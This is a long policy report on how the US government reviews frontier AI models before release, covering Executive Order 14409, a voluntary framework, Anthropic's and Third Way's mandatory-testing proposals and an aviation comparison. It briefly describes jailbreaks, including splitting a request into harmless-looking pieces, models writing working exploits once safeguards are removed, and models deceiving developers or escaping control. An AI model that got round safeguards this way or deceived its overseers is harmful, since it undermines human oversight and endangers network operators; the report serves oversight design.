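The federal review covers only cyber capabilities. Anthropic would test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of these. Reviewers should publish the list of risks they test for, the kinds of tests they run, the model versions they test, and how much computing power each attempt gets. They should keep the actual tasks secret, because a developer could train its model on them and make the scores meaningless.

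Testers will sometimes want to follow up an unexpected result. A good rule would let them, but require a written reason if the extra work threatens the deadline. De Mooy raises the more basic problem that much of the risk now comes from many models and tools working together. A test of one model on its own could miss what a developer's customers can do with fifty copies of it and access to a company's network. She doesn't expect the review to solve this yet, only to acknowledge it.

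It also matters who does the testing. Under the order, the NSA director has a large part in setting the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the technical skill to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors, with the agencies still making the final decision. These centres don't take money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they depend on Defense Department contracts, so they could resist pressure from a company more easily than pressure from the government.

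A deadline needs a start date, a short list of reasons for pausing it, and a rule for what happens when it expires. De Mooy wants a maximum period followed by release by default. Officials who still want to restrict the model would have to cite a specific legal power and explain why it applies.

The argument for this default is that officials could otherwise block a model by doing nothing, without explaining themselves or giving the developer a decision to appeal. The argument against it is that an understaffed agency might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. A developer could also exploit the default by answering questions slowly. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants every review to end in a judgment on whether the model is safe to release, which approval by default would not provide.

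Most of this could be dealt with if the agency could take one extension, with written reasons, and the clock stopped whenever the developer was late with an answer. If the agency regularly misses its deadlines, allowing release by default becomes much harder to defend.

### The decision, the reasons and the appeal

De Mooy would limit reviewers to five outcomes. They could clear the model, clear it with conditions, allow limited deployment, delay it for a fixed time while they gather more evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. A closed list stops officials from inventing a new kind of restriction during a review.

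A hold can be an order or only advice, depending on the law. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposed evaluator couldn't block a deployment, but the government could under Anthropic's proposal. Either arrangement can be transparent as long as everyone knows which one applies.

Limited deployment, or staged access, requires someone to decide who gets a model first. De Mooy calls the government's unexplained choice of roughly 100 organisations industrial policy without accountability. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives a new model to its own party's national committee before an election, but not to the other party's. Nobody has reported this happening, but an outsider would have no way to detect it.

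The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water utility or a hospital network might qualify because many people depend on its computers, even if it has no contacts in Washington. Reviewers would still have to check that an applicant can keep the model secure, which small utilities may find difficult.

Whatever the outcome, the developer should get a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard that the reviewers applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. If the reviewers restrict the model, De Mooy also wants them to state how the developer can get the restriction lifted. Otherwise engineers can only guess which fix would satisfy the reviewers. Written reasons also help the next developer and make it possible to check whether reviewers treat similar models alike, as Anthropic wants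 the law to require.

De Mooy wants appeals to go to a second government authority that played no part in the original decision. One option Anthropic suggests is to require the agency to ask a court for any penalty or restriction. Under that option, the agency could issue temporary orders in emergencies, but they would lapse unless the court upheld them. The Center for American Progress would add a possible override by Congress. How much courts would restrain a determined White House is debatable, but any appeal has to be fast because the model in dispute may be out of date six months after a decision.

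These proposals offer less to outsiders who want to contest a clearance, although Anthropic's would let independent evaluators publish their disagreements with a company's risk assessment.

### Monitoring and reopening after release

Sexton calls a finding that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact". After release, users find new jailbreaks, and developers connect models to new tools. CAISI's agreements already allow for more tests at that stage, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

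A standing review also needs rules on what a developer must report and what reopens a decision. Anthropic proposes that developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its definition covers the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. It doesn't cover a jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone, so under this definition alone, Anthropic wouldn't have had to report the jailbreak that led to the June order against Fable 5.

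Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can consider an emergency order. That deals with the worst cases, but most jailbreaks are less serious. For those, a regime needs a severity scale, a deadline for reproducing the problem, and a range of responses well short of withdrawing the model. Sexton would make every decision to block or release a model time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible.

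### What to publish and what to keep secret

A testing regime can publish its rules without publishing everything that testers learn. De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades, the United States has kept its assessment methods classified but published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that bring a product under control, so companies could find out their obligations.

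The executive order classifies the benchmarking process, but its text doesn't require secrecy for the framework around it. Yet *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials wouldn't even disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

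Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 organisations signed, accepts that officials may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but asks for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It also warns that if only the largest companies see the rules, smaller and open-source developers will be at a disadvantage. They would have to build a model before finding out what the government wanted.

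Some things should clearly stay secret:

- the tasks in the tests
- instructions for a working jailbreak
- software flaws that nobody has patched
- intelligence about foreign governments
- the developer's trade secrets

Some of these can become public later. For instance, there is much less reason to hide a flaw once users have installed a patch. De Mooy argues that the existence, length and outcome of a review should never be classified. She wants yearly statistics, unclassified reports to Congress and a prompt public notice of any restriction. Such a notice could show foreign spies which company's servers are worth attacking, but it would rarely reveal much new because companies already advertise their models' abilities.

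A public summary can connect the open and secret parts. Anthropic's proposal for company risk reports offers a good standard. Someone who reads only the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. The company would have to describe the nature of each redaction, and an independent evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. The same method could work for a government decision. The summary might report that a model wrote working exploits when testers removed its safeguards, and that a repaired classifier stopped the one serious jailbreak they found. An inspector general with access to the full file could confirm that the summary is fair.

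CAISI has shown that a government tester can publish useful results. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), CAISI has published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The letter responds to reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and asks officials to allow publication "to the extent possible". The DeepSeek reports are only a partial precedent because they covered openly released foreign models. A report on an unreleased American model would have to leave more out.

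If officials failed to report, De Mooy would require notice to an inspector general or Congress. If the failures continued, the programme would expire unless Congress renewed it. Transparency duties are common elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with reviews of drugs, vehicles and environmental permits, which all use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine.

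### An illustrative case: 30 days and a jailbreak

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to release a model called Heron, and Congress has given a testing agency the power to hold back models. The company and the model are invented, as are any time limits not taken from a proposal.

| Day | What happens | Rule fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days before submission | Larkfield gives notice that Heron will pass the public computing threshold. The agency confirms within five days that it needs a review. | Scope, notice period and time to answer |
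| 1 | Larkfield submits its test results, the model with and without safeguards, and the safeguard documents. Two engineers are on call. | Public checklist; the clock starts |
| 3 | The agency accepts the file as complete. | Two days to name anything missing |
| 3–14 | Testers measure what the unprotected version can do and try to jailbreak the protected one. | Public test categories, secret tasks |
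| 15 | The agency sends its findings. Unprotected, Heron writes working exploits. The safeguards fail if a user splits a request into harmless-looking pieces. | Written findings at the halfway point |
| 16–23 | Larkfield trains a new classifier, and testers attack it again. | One round of repair; the clock keeps running |
| 24–26 | Larkfield reads a draft decision and corrects a factual error. | Right to reply |
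| 28 | The agency clears Heron on condition that the classifier stays on for the public. Only vetted defenders may use a version without it. | Closed list of outcomes, written reasons, published access criteria |
| 30 | Larkfield releases Heron, and the agency publishes its summary. | Release by default if the agency has made no decision |

If the new classifier had failed, the agency could have limited Heron to vetted defenders or held it for another 14 days, stating what evidence it still needed. If Larkfield had objected to the condition, it could have released Heron with the classifier on while appealing to a separate panel, which would have had ten days to rule.

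On day 33, one of Larkfield's customers reports a jailbreak and says Heron has written a working exploit. The customer must send the prompts and results to the agency's reporting desk, even if its chief executive has already called the White House. Larkfield gets the same evidence that day and starts working on a fix. Testers have 72 hours to reproduce the jailbreak on Heron and try the same task on other models already available to the public.

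If the older models can also write the exploit, the agency has no grounds for reopening its decision. Larkfield gets two weeks to fix the weakness, the agency enters the report in a public log, and Heron stays online.

If the jailbreak does unlock the abilities that the classifier was supposed to block, the agency reopens the case and has to choose the narrowest measure that would work. It might have Larkfield turn off some coding features for the public, or suspend the public version if that isn't enough. The order gives the reasons and the test that a repaired classifier must pass. It lapses after 14 days unless the separate panel extends it. Vetted defenders keep their access, because their clearance never depended on the classifier. The public learns of the restriction, its legal basis and its end date the same day, but the prompts stay secret until the repair works.

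If the evidence on day 33 showed that attackers were already using the jailbreak, the agency could suspend the public version immediately, but only for the 72 hours its testers need.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic also came three days after release, but it contained no technical details, end date or test for lifting the restrictions. Cyber defenders lost access too. Law professor Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare that month, called it "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts".

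## The case for executive discretion and a voluntary framework

The imaginary review of Heron worked because someone had already decided what to test, how long to take and what to do about a failure. Defenders of executive discretion doubt that a government can decide those things in advance for a technology that changes this quickly. The Trump administration hasn't made its whole case in one place, but most of it appears in its order, its fact sheet and its officials' remarks.

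Speed is probably the best argument for executive discretion and a voluntary framework. A federal agency usually needs a year or more to write a binding regulation, because it has to publish a draft, collect comments and respond to them. Legislation can take even longer. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) praise the draft SAFE AI Act, but they think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Officials finished the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 in about two months.

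Between early 2025 and April 2026, models went from failing all of the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks to passing most of them, so a legislator who set a cyber threshold in early 2025 would have been guessing.

Officials also know things they can't publish. They may have intelligence about a foreign service that wants to misuse a model, or know of software flaws that would make good test material because no developer has seen them. If they had to prove their case in public before acting, they would have to expose that material or do without it. This is a good reason to classify tests and evidence, but a much weaker reason to conceal deadlines or who makes the decision, because neither would be of much use to a foreign spy.

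The administration talks most about how regulation could hurt American companies. In May, Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with the administration's cooperation with companies. At the end of September, Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

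How much a review would slow companies depends mainly on its length. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra by early September, roughly two months later. With a 90-day review, both models would have been under review at the same time. With a 30-day review, the first would have finished before the second began. The argument about delay is therefore strong against a long review, but a short mandatory review would delay a company no more than a voluntary one of the same length.

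Finally, officials need room to act on a finding nobody predicted, as they did with the Fable 5 jailbreak. Even the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The disagreement is over what should constrain this power once officials use it.

Another argument for a voluntary system, which officials rarely make, is that it may give government testers more access than a mandate would. Companies have given testers prototypes and unprotected models, and pointed out weak points, without any legal duty to do so. Under a mandate, their lawyers might hand over only what the statute required. But the cooperation isn't purely voluntary. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and the Commerce Department had shown in June what could happen to a company out of favor.

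### Executive Order 14409

Tech Policy Press reported that some administration officials at first likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. Around that time the investor David Sacks, an advocate for the tech industry, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Sacks had blindsided White House staff who believed he supported the order.

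The May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called this the industry's "latest victory". In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, called the cut a minor win, because the rest of the order was much the same and the government would still set the standard for which models it covers. The 30-day limit looks like a compromise between the two sides and may have little to do with how long the tests take.

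#### Sections 1 and 2: policy and defence

Section 1 commits the administration to working with companies and avoiding "overly burdensome regulation". It also concedes that advanced AI raises new national security problems that agencies must address together.

Section 2, the longest part of the order, is about securing computer systems. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian government systems and to look for grant money for tools that find software flaws. The Treasury was to lead a new clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would share the work of finding flaws, confirming them and distributing patches. If the clearinghouse works, it would shrink the backlog of known but unpatched flaws, which is one of the main reasons to delay a model with strong hacking skills. But funding may be a problem. The Congressional Research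 Service noted in July that the Treasury had made no specific request to fund the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

#### Section 3: the model review

The review starts with a classified benchmark. Several agencies develop tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

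A secret threshold keeps developers from tuning a model to score just below it, but it also keeps honest developers from planning for it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the NSA's lead role a "significant institutional choice", and there is a good case for it. The NSA's staff study attacks on real, defended networks, which the British institute's simulation didn't reproduce, so they are probably better placed to judge what a model could do to such a network. However, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that in August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, whereas the order provides access only to covered ones.

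The rest of the review is optional for developers. They can ask in advance whether a model will count as covered, give the government 30 days of access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

It makes some sense for officials and the developer to choose partners together, because officials know which banks or water systems are most exposed and the developer knows what it takes to run the model securely. Section 2 lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might get covered models. How officials have chosen partners so far has led to accusations of political favouritism.

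Section 3 ends with the clause that officials cite most often, which states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. As worded in the Federal Register, the clause prevents anyone from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't stop an agency from using a different law. In July, a White House official interpreted it more broadly, to mean that the order rules out all such requirements.

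#### Sections 4 and 5: criminals and existing powers

Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This fits the administration's general approach of threatening criminal penalties for people who misuse a model and negotiating with the company that built it.

Section 5 consists mostly of standard clauses, including one that preserves the authority other laws already give agencies. That clause mattered ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to impose a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department didn't violate the clause against licensing, because that clause never applied to export law. A company that read the order as a promise of no licences misread it, although the White House had encouraged that reading.

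The Congressional Research Service found other weaknesses in the voluntary design. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Government systems would also hold sensitive details about the most capable models, which would make those systems a target for attackers.

### The August framework

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. On 3 August, a White House official said it had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had given feedback on a draft. Officials went over the text with a larger group of invited companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reported that they were reviewing the "current draft", so the text may still have been open to changes.

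Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to the reporters of Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of either of those two terms.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. Nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
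- During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments. Only some employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they will release.

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so the exemption for open models is a separate policy choice. An open model could pass the NSA's cyber benchmark and still go unreviewed. One practical reason for the exemption may be that a developer can't recall an open model once people have copies, but that makes a check before release more valuable. Foreign developers are also beyond the framework's reach. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going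 to be the right tool" for advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

If Chinese companies can release strong open models whenever they like, a long delay for American models gives up part of the lead that Trump wants to protect. The review also provides less security than it seems to, because an attacker who can't get the newest American model can use a somewhat weaker Chinese one.

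Asking for nearly finished models is sensible if the aim is to learn what the public will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix serious problems. Because several offices are involved and nobody is in charge, a company could also satisfy the NSA and then find that another official had concerns. The framework as described wouldn't prevent a repeat of June, when Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant agency to approve GPT-5.6.

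#### Why officials kept it private

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. That doesn't explain why the framework should be withheld, and neither do the arguments for discretion. Officials can publish who runs the review and still keep their tests secret and stay free to act in an emergency.

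The secrecy even works against the voluntary approach. Companies outside the briefings might not opt in because they don't know enough about the framework, according to Semafor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes heavy regulation and would be expected to support a voluntary framework. But he told Semafor that the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

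R Street also signed the September letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, along with the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive group Public Citizen. The signatories reminded Trump that Congress was working on its own rules for frontier models and needed to see the administration's version first.

The White House doesn't appear to have published the framework since CBS News found it unreleased in September. The public therefore can't tell how many models have gone through the review, whether officials kept to 30 days, or whether a review has ever changed a release.

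### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

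Much of the White House AI task force's work is about the accord that six companies had signed at the White House a few days earlier. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Clayton may go further and let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

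On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, its members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reported that they didn't discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

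A working reporting system would fix one problem from June, when news of the Fable 5 jailbreak reached the government by a route that is still in dispute. But it wouldn't make clear what officials will do with a report. In October the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they didn't set a deadline for notification or define an adequate fix.

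On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January each company should have minimum internal standards in place, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

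These are the firmest dates the voluntary approach has produced, and officials secured them in only about two months. But the companies can still withdraw, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December could release its next two models before the audit is finished.

The task force has done little in public about the review of releases itself. It hasn't published the framework, explained the threshold or said who makes the final decision about a model. It may do so before its 120 days run out.

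### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, gives the general theory behind this dispute. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the government works out what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court or official decides most of this afterwards, when a case comes up.

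A rule takes more work to write than a standard because lawmakers have to study the problem in advance, but it is easier to use. Drivers can read the speed limit instead of paying a lawyer to predict what speed a judge will call excessive, and the judge only has to establish how fast the car was going. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

So the choice depends largely on how often the same kind of case comes up. Suppose that writing a rule costs an extra amount *W*, and that using it saves an amount *s* in each case. Over *n* cases, the rule pays for itself if

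*n* × *s* > *W*

Writing a detailed rule for a situation that will arise once or never is wasted effort. Kaplow's example is negligence law. Accidents are common, but they happen in so many different ways that lawmakers couldn't sensibly write a rule for each, so courts ask whether someone took reasonable care.

In June 2026, officials could reasonably argue for discretion because they needed to see a few cases before they knew what a good rule would look like. Both of that month's interventions were the first of their kind, and they had little in common, since one began with a jailbreak after release and the other with a model's capabilities before release.

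But new cases kept arising. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and GPT-5.6 went on general release a month later. By 21 July, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) had described two more, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 were out by early September. Four developers had released six models in about three months, or one every two weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether all six passed the classified threshold, but Anthropic and OpenAI alone account for four. Officials had also begun to treat these models as a single kind of case. One of Axios' sources said in June that the government's practice was now to intervene with any model as capable as Mythos.

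Defenders of discretion can still fairly object that a threshold for AI goes out of date much faster than a speed limit. Whether a threshold is worth writing depends on how many models reviewers can judge with it before they have to rewrite it. Suppose, using invented figures, that writing a threshold takes 600 days of staff time and that having it saves the agency and the developer a combined 100 days per review. It would then take six reviews to recover the time spent writing it, or about three months at last summer's pace. If the threshold lasted a year, it would save more than four times the days spent writing it. If it became obsolete after two months, officials would have done better to judge each model separately.

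That reply works only for the parts of a review that depend on what models can do. A deadline, a duty to give written reasons and a rule about who decides don't go out of date when a better model appears. Officials could write them once and use them for every release, so Kaplow's argument is a reason to set them now, even if the threshold has to remain a matter of judgment for a while.

His argument also gives little support to secrecy. A standard gets easier to use over time because people learn from each published decision how officials will treat the next similar case. The government published no reasoned decision about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, so the next developer had almost nothing to work from. The classified threshold is in some ways worse. The government must do all the work of writing a rule, and NSA staff can then apply it fairly easily, but a developer that can't read it has to guess,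 just as it would under a vague standard.

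## The case for mandatory testing with a power to block

Published deadlines and written reasons would make a voluntary review fairer, but a developer could still decline to take part or release the model despite the findings. Sexton, in the Third Way memo, argues that Americans would never let companies opt out of safety checks in other risky industries. Supporters of mandatory testing want Congress to require the tests and let the government block releases that would be too dangerous.

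The idea is older than the June interventions. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, discussed licensing frontier models at a time when the case for it was based mostly on forecasts. Three years later, the head of a leading developer called for a power to block releases and cited his own company's model as evidence.

### Why Anthropic changed its position

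In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for binding regulation on 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5 and two days before the Commerce Department's order against it. He says he hadn't asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024, although he thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape its developers' control, he didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have created a lot of pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

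Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary policy. Amodei writes that if a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter may well take up 95% of its compliance work (an illustrative figure), while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A statute is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that disclosures would eventually show lawmakers which risks to target. Amodei thinks lawmakers can now identify those risks. He says Mythos Preview proved that frontier models pose real cyber risks, and he expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon.

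His case is strongest for hacking, where the British institute's tests and more than a thousand confirmed software flaws support it. For biological weapons and loss of control, he still relies partly on forecasts, so a detailed law on those risks could repeat the mistake he describes. Requiring developers to test for both and publish the results would be less risky than setting a pass mark now.

Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation. He argues that frontier models, like aircraft, should go through technical testing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Amodei also says that AI may later resemble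 nuclear material more than aircraft, which could justify harsher rules, but he doesn't want to write those yet.

### What Anthropic's framework would require

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published with the essay, turns this into a list of obligations. It covers only developers that exceed the 10²⁵-operation training threshold and meet either the $500 million revenue test or the $1 billion research-spending test. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic is open to a threshold based on capabilities later.

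Anthropic chose its four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research) because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its proposals, leaves matters such as child safety and consumer protection to the states. Anthropic also opposes any federal law that overrides state rules on catastrophic risk unless the federal rules are at least as strong.

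Each covered developer would publish a safety framework, issue system cards, report on its overall risks at least every six months, and certify each year that it had followed its own framework. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review.

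Companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depends on one developer's fees. Government testers could eventually take over the job.

A developer that skipped an evaluation or failed to report an incident would face civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue. The law would also ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements and protect staff who report problems.

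#### How a block would work

Anthropic is less sure about how the government should stop a dangerous model, so it offers options. In the main one, an agency reads the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews, and looks for one of four violations:

- The developer hasn't completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
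- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards on.

The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model that people are already using.

However, no step in this process requires a developer to wait for approval. A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, and the evaluator reviews a risk report that may be up to six months old. At the pace of summer 2026, a model could be released and replaced between two reports. The essay's aviation comparison suggests a much stricter requirement than the framework contains, because an aircraft can't enter service until the FAA certifies it. Lawmakers could add such a requirement to the framework.

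Anthropic also proposes three limits on the agency, which lawmakers could combine or leave out. The agency might have to go to court for any remedy. It might be allowed to act only on the four violations, whatever its own opinion of the risk. It might also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard and give developers a fast way to challenge its decisions.

With all three limits in place, Amazon's jailbreak report couldn't have led directly to an order against Fable 5. An evaluator, or Anthropic itself, would first have had to find a significant risk of catastrophe, and the agency would then have had to go to court. These steps protect developers from orders based on a phone call. They also make the agency depend heavily on the evaluator, because few companies will publish a finding that their own product could cause a catastrophe. If the evaluator is timid or misses something,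 the agency has no grounds to act.

The framework doesn't mention the export-control law that the Commerce Department used in June. Unless Congress limited that power too, officials who found the new process slow could send another confidential letter.

### Third Way's stricter gate

Sexton's memo of 20 August is shorter and in some ways tougher. His central demand is that nobody should release a frontier model until an independent evaluation has found it safe. His eight attributes of a good system match Anthropic's framework in some places and go beyond it in others.

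| Attribute | Sexton | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory | Any lab releasing a frontier model in the US, defined by training volume and capability | Only developers that also pass the revenue or spending test |
| Comprehensive | Independent judgment on safety before launch | Regular independent evaluation, no approval before launch |
| Continuous and iterative | Oversight throughout development and after release | Risk reports at least every six months |
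| Tiered | Defenders of critical infrastructure get access first | No required order of access |
| Flexible | Time limits on decisions, which officials can reverse where possible | Bans last until the developer corrects the violation; emergency orders lapse without court approval |
| Transparent | Evaluations as open as practicable | Public system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews |
| Pro-competitive | Rules light enough not to deter responsible competitors | Exemption for smaller developers |
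| Classified and unclassified | Evaluators consult intelligence and security agencies | Intelligence agencies help develop cyber tests |

The broader scope matters because a small company could train a dangerous model. That company might have no obligations to the government under Anthropic's framework, but Third Way's would cover it. Sexton would also base the decision about each model partly on classified information, which could reveal, for example, that a foreign intelligence service was preparing to exploit a weakness in the model.

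Sexton says less about how to restrain the reviewers. The memo doesn't include a list of risks, a penalty scale or an appeal process. He writes that he doesn't want to give the government a "standing veto", and that the White House in effect has one already. But if a model that fails the review can't go on sale, somebody has a veto. His point is that evidence and a published process should decide how officials use it.

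He considers two possible reviewers. CAISI could get classified information easily and would sit in the same department as the export-control bureau. But government agencies can be slow, and giving an executive agency the final decision makes it easier for the White House to interfere. Private auditors (IVOs) might be faster and less exposed to politics, but they would have more trouble getting classified information, and could end up approving models without real scrutiny because the labs they audit would pay them. He also objects that the FRONTIER Act, which relies on such auditors, doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

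Either way, Sexton thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million a year. Its budget is $15 million.

### What aviation shows about delegated checks

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve an aircraft's design and a production certificate to approve the manufacturer's ability to build it. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate. Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so approving a frontier model would be most like approving a design.

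The early part of FAA certification could transfer well to AI. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), before formal testing the agency sets the "certification basis", the rules that a particular design must meet, and can add special conditions for unusual features. The manufacturer then proposes tests, analyses or simulations to show that it complies with each rule, and the FAA decides whether that plan is sound.

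A permanent process can include requirements that officials write for one product, as long as the developer gets them before the tests begin. This would help answer the objection that any AI threshold soon becomes obsolete, because an AI agency could keep its procedure for years and agree on new tests with each developer.

Aviation is a worse guide to timing. The FAA says certification takes five to nine years for a new aircraft type and three to five for a modified one. Its certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. Frontier developers release new models every few months. They also can't prove that a model will resist every jailbreak, whereas aircraft engineers can calculate how much load a wing should bear and then test it.

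Even with that staff, the FAA delegates many checks. Since the 1920s it has let qualified outsiders do some of its work, and in 2005 it set up a programme that gave aircraft manufacturers more authority. Some Boeing employees now act on the agency's behalf. The FAA denies that this amounts to self-certification and argues delegation gives it more expertise than it could have on its own.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

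The 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this system. The aircraft's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors measuring the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people.

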